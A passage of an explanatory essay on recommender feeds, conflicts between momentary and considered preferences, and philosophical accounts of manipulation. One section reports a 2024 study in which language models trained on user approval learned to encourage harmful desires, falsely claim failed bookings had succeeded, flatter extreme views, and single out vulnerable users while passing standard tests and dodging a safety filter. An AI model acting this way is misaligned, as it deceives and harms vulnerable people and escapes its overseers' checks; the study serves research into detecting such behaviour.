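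An operator who knew which kind of content it had could decide whether to add reminders to take a break. In the model, such a reminder is an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the user's appetite for content intact. If reminders worth nothing in themselves replaced a tenth of the clips in feed D, the user's net gain would rise from 1 to about 13, and her session would shrink from 29 items to 17. In feed A, the same reminders would reduce her gain from 20 to about 19, because they would interrupt someone who was going to stop anyway.

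The operator needs more than session lengths to find out which kind it has. Raghavan proposes turning autoplay off and seeing whether people watch less of a certain type of content, which would suggest that it is particularly moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing how long people want to spend on the platform with how long they actually spend. They warn against just minimising the difference, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

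The model assumes that the user can accurately forecast how a session will go, and that an evening's viewing does not change how much she wants to watch the next day. These simplifications matter on real platforms, and both conflict with the results of the phone-use experiment described below.

### Which item a user picks

On an app like Maya's the next clip starts by itself, so the main question is when she stops. On services such as YouTube and Netflix, people choose from a menu, and a system has to consider which item they will pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two numbers for each user. Enrichment, u, is the value she gets from consuming it, and temptation, v, is its immediate appeal apart from that value. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

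choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A user with a λ of 1 always picks the most enriching option, and a user with a λ of 0 always picks the most tempting one. The options include the user's outside option, which is whatever she would do instead of using the service. Suppose Maya is browsing a video service one evening and her λ is 0.3.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score |
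|---|---|---|---|
| Video essay | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Short clip | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Outside option: scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Outside option: studying | 9 | 1 | 3.4 |

If she would otherwise be scrolling through another app, a system that recommends only the most enriching item, the essay, will lose her, because the essay scores 3.8 and scrolling scores 5.2. She then gets an enrichment of 1. A system that recommends what she is most likely to click will offer the clip, which gives her 2. Recommending only the comedy works best, because it beats scrolling with a score of 6.7 and gives her 6. If the system adds the clip to the menu, she will pick the clip, and her enrichment will fall back to 2. An extra option can therefore crowd out a better one, whereas in a standard model of choice it can do no harm because the user can ignore it.

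Now suppose that she would otherwise be studying. Studying has an enrichment of 9 but a choice score of only 3.4, lower than anything on the platform. Even the essay would draw her away from it, and she would lose one point of enrichment, so it is best to recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* also allows for making no suggestion, and it offers two tests. The first is whether a suggestion will probably leave the user better off than doing nothing, and the second is how far it falls short of the best thing she could have found herself. The essay would pass the first test but might fail the second, depending on how much of a shortfall the designer tolerates.

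A real system would not know whether Maya was about to scroll or study. Anwar and colleagues prove that if it knows everything else, including how likely each outside option is, its best strategy is to calculate the enrichment she can expect if each item were the only one on offer, then recommend the item with the highest figure. With the comedy on offer, Maya gets 6 whether she would otherwise have scrolled or studied. With nothing on offer, she gets 9 if she studies and 1 if she scrolls. The system should therefore recommend nothing if she would study on more than five evenings in eight, and the comedy otherwise.

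One of the three authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

The system can't observe enrichment or temptation directly, so it has to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues estimate them by comparing people's choices with the ratings they give afterwards. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it, and that the platform can learn how enriching people's outside options are on average, perhaps from short surveys.

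They tried the method on MovieLens, which has 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The data do not show which films people were recommended or which they passed over, so they simulated this. They sampled users and films, put each user's ratings in order of time, and worked out what a recommender based on ratings would have suggested at each point. If a user had rated a film outside the sample, the team counted that film as an outside option. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They then fitted their model and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their method gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings or on clicks.

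This evidence is limited because the simulated users chose films according to the choice-score formula, with numbers that the team had estimated and then treated as true. A method designed to be optimal under that formula should win. The result suggests that the method would help if people choose as the model assumes, but the simulation did not test whether they do.

In a separate simulation with invented users, recommending what people were most likely to click sometimes helped them more than recommending what they rated most highly. This happened when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, because the clickable items kept people away from something worse. Serving momentary wants can therefore be the better of these two crude policies, depending on what people would do instead.

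### Films left on the shelf

To show that the conflict exists outside models, researchers need to observe what the same people choose in advance and what they choose in the moment. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, found records of both kinds of choice at Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted. On the most popular plan they could hold three at a time, with no late fees, and whenever they returned one the company sent the next available film on the list. The list shows what a customer wanted to watch later, and the order of her returns suggests what she felt like watching once she had the discs.

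Milkman and colleagues needed to know which films people thought they should watch and which they wanted to watch, so they asked 145 American volunteers to rate a random selection of films on both counts. They then used the ratings of 500 films that Quickflix also stocked to predict scores for its whole library of about 17,000, based on features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, scored at the "should" end, and *Alien vs. Predator* scored near the "want" end.

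The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about 17 per cent, or a day and a half, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The team also looked at 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, where the customer had ranked the first above the second. Customers returned the second film first 13.3 per cent of the time when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3 per cent of the time when it was less of a "should" film. After the team adjusted for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points.

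These effects are small, though the gap in reversals may be an underestimate, since some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived. A customer might also have good reason to keep a serious film until she has a free evening and the energy for it. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers kept serious films for less extra time as they gained experience, which would be odd if waiting had been the best policy. But experienced customers may also have learned which serious films they enjoy, which would shorten the delay without any improvement in self-control.

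Even so, the study shows a problem with relying on revealed preference. Putting the documentary at the top of the list and watching the action film first were both choices, so both reveal a preference in the ordinary sense. We can't determine from these choices alone which preference a system should serve.

### Paying to use less

A DVD customer who puts off a documentary may not mind the delay. Stronger evidence of conflict comes from people who try to restrain themselves. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned them to different treatments and followed them for about three months.

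One treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it before the temptation arose. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent of people set one, and average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Weak guilt would not easily explain why people would pay for a tool that only restricts app use they could cut back for free.

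The other treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The researchers take this as a sign of habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want to use it more later. Habits don't necessarily make people worse off, but they compound the effect of poor self-control. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), adds that people pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

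The team fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The amount varied widely, and was below 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and above 100 for 13 per cent. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42 per cent wanted no change, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. An operator that assumed everyone was secretly like Maya would be wrong about a large share of its users.

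These numbers may not hold for today's apps. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the study began early in the pandemic, before short video became so widespread. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. However, the estimate of overuse rose when the team reweighted the sample to resemble the US population.

Using the apps less had only small effects on well-being. The payment group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, and the smaller gain in the limit group was not statistically significant. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. In an experiment that Allcott and other co-authors published in 2025, deactivating Facebook or Instagram for five additional weeks improved a similar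 index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

These gains could be small even if many people are in conflict, because someone who gives up an app loses the part of each session that she wanted as well as the part she didn't. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user of feed D watches 19 more clips than she wants, yet quitting would leave her almost exactly as well off. Allcott and colleagues similarly put the annual cost of overuse in the United States at roughly $20 billion, while estimates of the benefit that consumers get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Some of that use may also reflect a collective trap, in which people stay on a platform because everyone they know is there.

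The same team is now studying how strict a limit should be. In the 2020 experiment, some participants who reached a limit could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If an urge fades quickly, a short wait may be enough to bring people's decisions closer to those they would have made in advance. A short wait also leaves them free to continue if they have a good reason.

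Allcott and colleagues suggest a distinction for designers much like the one between feeds B and C. Some features entertain people in a way that makes them want to allow themselves more time in future, while others make people want to restrict their future use. Both increase the hours people spend, so to tell them apart an operator would need to find out what users would choose in advance. The team says more research on this distinction would be useful.

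### Is the planning self the real one?

All of this work tends to treat the preferences people form in advance as the correct ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to regard the planning self's preferences as the "actual" ones. Every net gain in the table of feeds is a gain to the planning self. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted too, the nine extra clips in feed C might be a benefit.

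Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise purified preferences for presupposing an inner rational agent, and their criticism applies here too. When economists find that someone chooses differently at different times, they often call one of the choices a mistake. Their standard of correctness is what she would choose with perfect attention and self-control. But if she reasoned perfectly, her preferences might still change with the situation. For example, she could want cake when it is in front of her and fruit when it is not.

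The objection also applies to a suggestion by Anwar and colleagues. They say that their system is not really paternalistic, because any system has to decide which self to serve. They imagine letting users choose at the outset between their recommender and one that maximises engagement, and they expect users always to pick theirs, since it would better serve the self making the choice. But the choice may depend on when users are asked. At breakfast Maya might well pick the recommender that sends her to bed, but at one in the morning she might pick the other. Asking at breakfast assumes that her preference then should override her later one.

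The best reply is that a considered preference can deserve more weight without belonging to a truer self. When Maya plans her evening, she can take into account both the fun of the clips and how she will feel the next day. In the middle of the session she is thinking mostly about the next 36 seconds. Her plan is usually the better guide because it reflects more of what matters to her, and we can say so without imagining a perfectly rational person inside her. (Some philosophers would add that she identifies with one of her desires and not the other, an idea that belongs with reflective endorsement.)

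Participants in the experiment chose their own limits and were willing to pay for them, so economists did not have to imagine those limits. The estimate that 31 per cent of use is due to poor self-control depends on treating the earlier preference as the standard, but the finding that 89 per cent of people set limits does not require that assumption.

A critic could answer that the planner can bind her later self only because she comes first. If Maya at one in the morning could cancel the next day's alarm and make it impossible to reset, she might do that too, and nobody would take it as proof that she was right. This seems correct, so the case for considered preferences has to rest on how much they take into account, and they sometimes take less into account than the momentary want does.

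Suppose a nurse decides on Sunday to spend Wednesday evening watching a lecture on statistics. By Wednesday she has worked a double shift and wants to watch a comedy instead. Her new preference reflects a need for rest that she did not foresee on Sunday. In the terms used by Anwar and colleagues, the comedy has become more enriching and the lecture less so. A system that had fixed both scores on Sunday would wrongly push her towards the lecture. The Quickflix customers who left a documentary unwatched after a hard week may have been just as sensible.

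Other plans are too strict from the start. A man whose parents taught him that entertainment is idleness might set his limit at zero minutes and gladly pay to keep it there. Most evenings he is lonely and wants to watch an hour of a comedy that he and his brother used to enjoy. He passes the test for a real conflict because he binds himself in advance and would pay to do so. But his plan gives no weight to pleasure or to the memory of his brother, and there is little reason to think it serves him better than the hour of comedy would.

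An operator can't tell from a log whether a user who breaks her own limit is more like Maya or the nurse. Letting her extend the limit after a two-minute wait would help in both cases. The wait might be enough to get Maya to go to bed, and the nurse would lose two minutes of her comedy.

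## What manipulation is and when serving wants becomes manipulation

Someone can act against a person's considered preference without manipulating her. If Maya had planned to go home early and a friend opens a second bottle of wine, she may regret staying, but few people would say he manipulated her. They might if he had falsely told her that the last bus had gone. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on the question in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a September 2026 issue made up of their articles.

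### Five accounts of manipulation

An influential account in digital ethics treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Influence is hidden in this sense if the person is not aware of it and could not easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

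People often manipulate each other in the open, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells Anne Barnhill's example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps saying that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman's ploy stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done nothing different.

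Noggle's account, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he held that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. Philosophers who accept this account disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty or the manipulator only has to think it is.

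Nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve any trick, so other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it because refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to unify trickery and pressure. He now argues that a manipulator always gets someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces an akratic choice, meaning one against the person's better judgement.

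On Klenk's account, a person manipulates someone if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. This can be manipulation even if she has excellent reasons. For example, a school board that rearranges a cafeteria so that pupils pick healthier food is manipulating them, on this account, because it chose the arrangement for its effect and not to show them why vegetables are good for them. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness and now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the earlier word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them scheme with great care.

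In the Harvard Gazette article, Cass Sunstein prefers to define manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He says manipulators exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term, unrealistic optimism and limited attention.

### Five cases

These definitions overlap so much that their differences are easier to see in examples. Consider the following.

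- A grocer puts sweets beside the till because people in a queue buy on impulse.
- A novelist ends each chapter with the heroine in danger so that readers will turn the page.
- An editor runs the headline "Beloved actor gone at 54" over a report that he has left a television series.
- An app starts the next clip after five seconds unless the user stops it. The operator chose this design because people watched for longer in tests.
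- A feed has learned that when Maya opens the app late, having messaged nobody all day, she stays longer if the clips show warm people talking to the camera as if to a friend. On those nights it shows her such clips. No employee knows about the pattern.

The verdicts below come from applying each definition to the cases, and its supporters might dispute some of them.

| Case | Covert influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference | Disrespect for reflective choice |
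|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets at the till | No | No | No | Yes | Slightly |
| Cliffhanger | No | No | Slightly | Depends on the novelist | No |
| Misleading headline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autoplay | Probably not | No | Slightly | Yes | Probably |
| Feed that knows when Maya is lonely | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |

The headline comes closest to counting as manipulation on every account. It exerts no pressure, but pressure is usually offered as only one form of manipulation, so its absence gives little reason to think the editor wasn't manipulative.

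The accounts disagree about whether the grocer manipulates his customers. His sweets are in plain view, they taste as good as they look, and nobody minds if a shopper leaves them on the shelf. But he put them there for their effect, as the school board did with its vegetables. On Noggle's newer account, the answer depends on the shopper. Someone who fancies some chocolate makes no mistake in buying it, but someone who has sworn off sugar makes one if she gives in while judging that she shouldn't. The same display could therefore manipulate one customer and not the next. Autoplay would likewise manipulate Maya when she thinks she ought to stop, but not someone who is happy to go on.

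Whether a cliffhanger shows indifference depends on the novelist. One who ends a chapter there because the story has reached a real crisis gives readers a reason to continue, since something worth knowing comes next. Another might end every chapter with a scream and explain it away on the next page, caring only that readers turn the page.

Maya's feed is the hardest case for the trickery account. If the clips lead her to feel that a stranger is her friend, the feeling does not fit the facts, but if they cheer her up, it may. On the covert account, the feed is manipulative only until she notices how it is influencing her. Klenk describes a Twitter user, Marianne, who believes that the algorithm favours posts that provoke her emotions. She knows that the radical accounts she follows are trying to do this, and she still becomes more resentful. If Maya worked out why all these kind faces were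 appearing and kept watching, it would be odd to say that the manipulation had stopped.

### The argument from indifference

In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk applies his definition to social media. He argues that some software, including the algorithms that choose what appears in newsfeeds, manipulates people because it aims for their engagement without aiming to show them reasons. This argument could be extended to any system built to serve momentary wants.

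1. The system picks items because they trigger a response, such as watching or replying.
2. It is indifferent to whether the response rests on reasons that the user would recognise.
3. Influence chosen in this way is manipulation.
4. So a system that optimises for momentary wants manipulates its users.

The opening claim is roughly true of a formula like X's, which ranks posts by what the user will probably do, but "trigger" may be too strong a word. The score predicts how she will respond if she sees the post, and the highest score may go to something she would have looked for anyway, such as her sister's wedding photographs. Zielnicki and colleagues found that on Netflix, about half of the extra viewing among users who saw a title recommended came from tastes they already had. A librarian also picks books by predicting how a reader will respond. So the system selects items for the response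 it predicts, which it may or may not cause.

Klenk defends the claim about indifference by arguing that aiming to maximise a behaviour necessarily displaces the aim of revealing reasons for it, just as nobody can intend both to leave a room and to stay in it. But unlike leaving and staying, keeping someone's attention and giving her good reasons are compatible, and a documentary maker can try to do both.

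Suppose a system that maximises attention can show Maya one of two clips about insomnia. One explains what helps, and the other frightens people about what happens if they don't sleep. If the model gives the first a 30 per cent chance of holding her attention and the second 31 per cent, the system will show her the frightening one. If the figures were reversed, it would show her the helpful one, but only because that clip scored higher. Klenk makes a similar observation about Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails new customers to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. The email gives them a reason to log an activity. But if the company sends it only because it brings the most people back, its aim is still to get them to return.

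An operator could avoid this indifference by removing misleading headlines whatever their scores, or by lowering the rank of items that users say they regret. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that recommender companies have had to deliberately push angry content and clickbait down their rankings. An operator who does this has begun to care why people respond, at least in those cases. The need to step in also suggests that the scores alone had been favouring such material.

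If influence chosen in this way is manipulation, then a great deal of music and comedy seems to be manipulation too. A comedian who tries out jokes in small clubs and keeps the ones that get a laugh is effectively running an A/B test, and isn't trying to give the audience a reason for anything. A songwriter who moves the last chorus up a key because audiences cheer when he does isn't trying to give them a reason either.

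Klenk could accept this result, because he uses the word "manipulation" without implying wrongdoing. On his account, a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now is manipulating him, though she need not be doing anything wrong. But if a feed manipulates Maya only in the sense in which a comedian manipulates her audience, it doesn't follow that the feed wrongs Maya or reduces her autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulation by online technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. People who accuse a platform of manipulation usually mean it as a criticism, and for that they need a reason to condemn the feed that doesn't also apply to the comedian.

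Jokes may help show when serving wants becomes manipulation. Klenk objects to Sunstein's definition because we often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings that involve no reflection, as when we laugh at something funny. The joke gives the audience a reason to laugh, and they grasp it in laughing, even if none of them could put it into words. If the theatre could get louder laughs by pumping laughing gas through the vents, a comedian who wanted people to laugh at her jokes would refuse, but one who cared only about the noise would use it. A system that maximises watch time is like the second comedian, because it aims to keep people watching whether or not the content gives them a good reason to.

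Being willing to use the gas is different from using it. A bookseller who cares only about money, and would happily sell you rubbish, may sell you the novel you came in for. He is indifferent to your reasons, but it would be strange to complain that he had manipulated you. Indifference therefore seems to make a system liable to manipulate people, and whether it does so on a particular night depends on which items scored best. This is a weaker conclusion than that indifference is itself manipulation. It is still not very comforting, since a system that tries thousands of items on millions of people will tend to find the manipulative ones wherever they exist.

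### When a system only supplies what people want

A defender of feeds might say that they serve users as a baker serves her customers when she notices that they prefer cinnamon buns and bakes more of them. The defender might add that everyone knows the feed is personalised, can close it with one gesture, and doesn't have to come back. Sunstein's liking for recommendation algorithms fits this view, and so does some of the writing on advertising. Critics have long accused advertising of creating desires in people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Arrington thought it very seldom manipulates anyone, and that Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power.

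*Disoriented and alone in the "experience machine"* (2021) argues that for personalisation to be harmless, people should enter a personalised space knowingly, be able to tell roughly who shares it with them, and be free to move to another. For example, someone who goes to see an obscure film at an arthouse cinema has passed through several filters, but she chose them, and she may notice a queue for an interesting Korean thriller on her way in. The paper objects that many platforms give users no way to turn personalisation off, so they can only accept it or leave.

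Defenders also point out that something has to come first in any feed, so the operator cannot avoid influencing people. The same argument comes up in debates about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, to make the rival late for his interview. The man was bound to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse knocking his rival off the train.

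Openness and an easy exit matter, but influence that has both can still be manipulative. Klenk retells a case from Moti Gorin about two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, openly hoping she will relapse. After a stressful day, she does. He manipulates her even though she knows what he is doing and could refuse every drink.

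Circumstances also matter. Suppose Maya tells the app at six o'clock that she is on her own tonight and would like half an hour of company. The system shows her the same friendly clips, based on the same statistics, and stops at half past six. This doesn't seem manipulative, because she asked for this kind of influence for her own purpose and it ended when she wanted it to. Theatre audiences do something similar when they buy tickets to a tragedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on the emotions in drama as a case in which the usual presumption against manipulation does not apply.

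Or suppose that she asks for nothing, and the app shows her its funniest clips, which would amuse her on any evening. They hold her attention because of their content, as a good cliffhanger does. In the original case, the kind faces work only because she is lonely, and she would scroll past them on most nights. The system has picked the time when she is least able to judge whether she wants to stay. Explaining the choice would probably also spoil the effect. Few people would happily keep watching under a notice saying "We chose these because you seem to have nobody to talk to", whereas readers know why chapters end on cliffhangers and enjoy them anyway.

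In the clearest cases of manipulation, the influence works through a weakness more than through the merits of the item, it targets the person or moment where that weakness is greatest, and the person has not asked for it and would object if she understood it. Each of these features is a matter of degree. Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that influences fall on a continuum according to how far they resemble operating a person like a mechanism. Autoplay belongs somewhere in the middle, because it relies on inertia but is visible and easy to cancel.

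A system that serves considered preferences can also manipulate people. Suppose an app knows Maya wants to be asleep by midnight, so from eleven o'clock it quietly fills her feed with dull clips until she gives up. She gets the bedtime she wanted, but the method is hidden from her and shows her no reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from returning to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. He may well be justified, but it would have been better to find another way. In Maya's case, the app could tell her the time instead.

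### Can software manipulate without intending to?

No employee set out to exploit Maya's loneliness, and it isn't obvious that software intends anything. Some accounts of manipulation require intent. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's theory as one in which the manipulator intentionally influences the other person's attitudes. On such a theory, a feed without intentions can't manipulate anyone, even if it behaves like a manipulator.

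Klenk replies that software has something like aims, and that this is enough. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, he replaces intention with the requirement that the influence is not accidental. A recommender's influence on Maya meets that requirement, because we can explain it by what the system optimises for. Marcia Baron suggests instead that a human manipulator need only intend some result and be reckless about how she gets it, which may describe many operators.

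Carroll and Chan, with Henry Ashton and David Krueger, describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes and look for ways to measure each one without asking whether software has a mind.

The first is incentive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows running from the system's decisions to its reward. If one path runs from the choice of clip, through Maya's mood, to the time she spends watching, the system has an incentive to affect her mood. Researchers use the same method to study incentives to shift what people want. But an incentive alone is not manipulation, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it. A system could also behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

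Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One proposed test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. If friendly clips stopped holding Maya's attention on lonely nights, an ordinary recommender would probably stop showing them once its predictions caught up. It might therefore count as having intent under this test, even though it only predicts whether she will watch the next clip. It is unclear whether that amounts to planning, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent. They also insist that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

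Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking users is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand how the system works, and people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether something influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Marianne fits neither description. She doesn't welcome what Twitter does to her mood, but she has plenty of acceptable alternatives to reading it, so nobody is coercing her.

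The last axis is harm. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it, so judging harm requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. Maya's lonely evening might have been worse with no clips, but better if she had rung a friend. For a whole platform, the comparison could be with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing a baseline involves value judgements that technical definitions can hide. Some researchers have tried to avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn would also count as manipulative.

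Maya's feed is clearly high on incentive and covertness, but harm is uncertain and intent is disputable. Intent would be much clearer if an engineer discovered the pattern and left it running because the figures were good, since a person would then be choosing to exploit her loneliness.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Outsiders rarely get the access needed to find such a pattern in a commercial feed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a related question in a simulation. They asked what happens when a developer trains a language model to earn a thumbs-up from its users instead of from paid annotators.

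The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of the tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who approved or disapproved of its replies. A training method designed for such feedback then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of situation.

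| Situation | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket | A booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on an action | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
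| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the booking conversations, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds suggesting that they were independent, and gave sensible feedback. The rest seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in this second group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate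 advice. It did so even when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

Training leads there because it rewards even small gains in approval. If 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement, honest advice for everyone gets 98 approvals and encouragement for everyone gets two. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 100 by encouraging only those two. Exploiting the two vulnerable users adds little, but nothing in the training target counts against it.

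This is also why such behaviour is hard to catch. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with people, the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

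Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter detected less reliably.

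When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This does not prove intent, because earlier studies found that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the model's reasoning, but they suggest that training on approval may also teach models to rationalise.

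The experiment shows what this kind of training does if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users vulnerable, and they acknowledge that the feedback does not represent real people in every setting. They argue that a very small minority of vulnerable users is enough for a model to learn manipulation. They did not test the models on real users, partly for ethical reasons and partly because repeatedly deploying and retraining them would be expensive. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

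Applying the result to feeds also requires an inference, because a recommender that only selects clips can't make up a successful booking. But the targeting result depends only on the system having some sign of who is vulnerable and a reward for acting on it, and Maya's feed has both. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the experiment can't show what a system might learn to do to someone who uses it every night for a year.

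## Systems that change the wants they serve

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, asks whether someone would improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. After the first injection, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and the person supplies as much as you will ever need. The desire becomes painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and you spend the rest of each day as you did before.

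Parfit imagines addicting you to a drug and giving you enough of it to satisfy your craving every day. If welfare is measured by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting unsatisfied ones, he has made your life better. You would rather not be an addict, and that desire goes unsatisfied every day, but it may be much weaker than the craving. If each injection satisfies a desire of strength 10 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 2, you gain 8 a day, or 2,920 a year. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. His case matters for automated media because a system that aims to satisfy wants can succeed either by finding what people already want or by getting them to want what it can supply.

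Parfit argues against fixing the sum by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since she would then not be in pain. The revised sum would ignore her desire and imply that pain isn't bad for her. He instead suggests counting only global preferences, which concern a whole part of someone's life or her life as a whole. This would include your wish not to be an addict but leave out each morning's craving.

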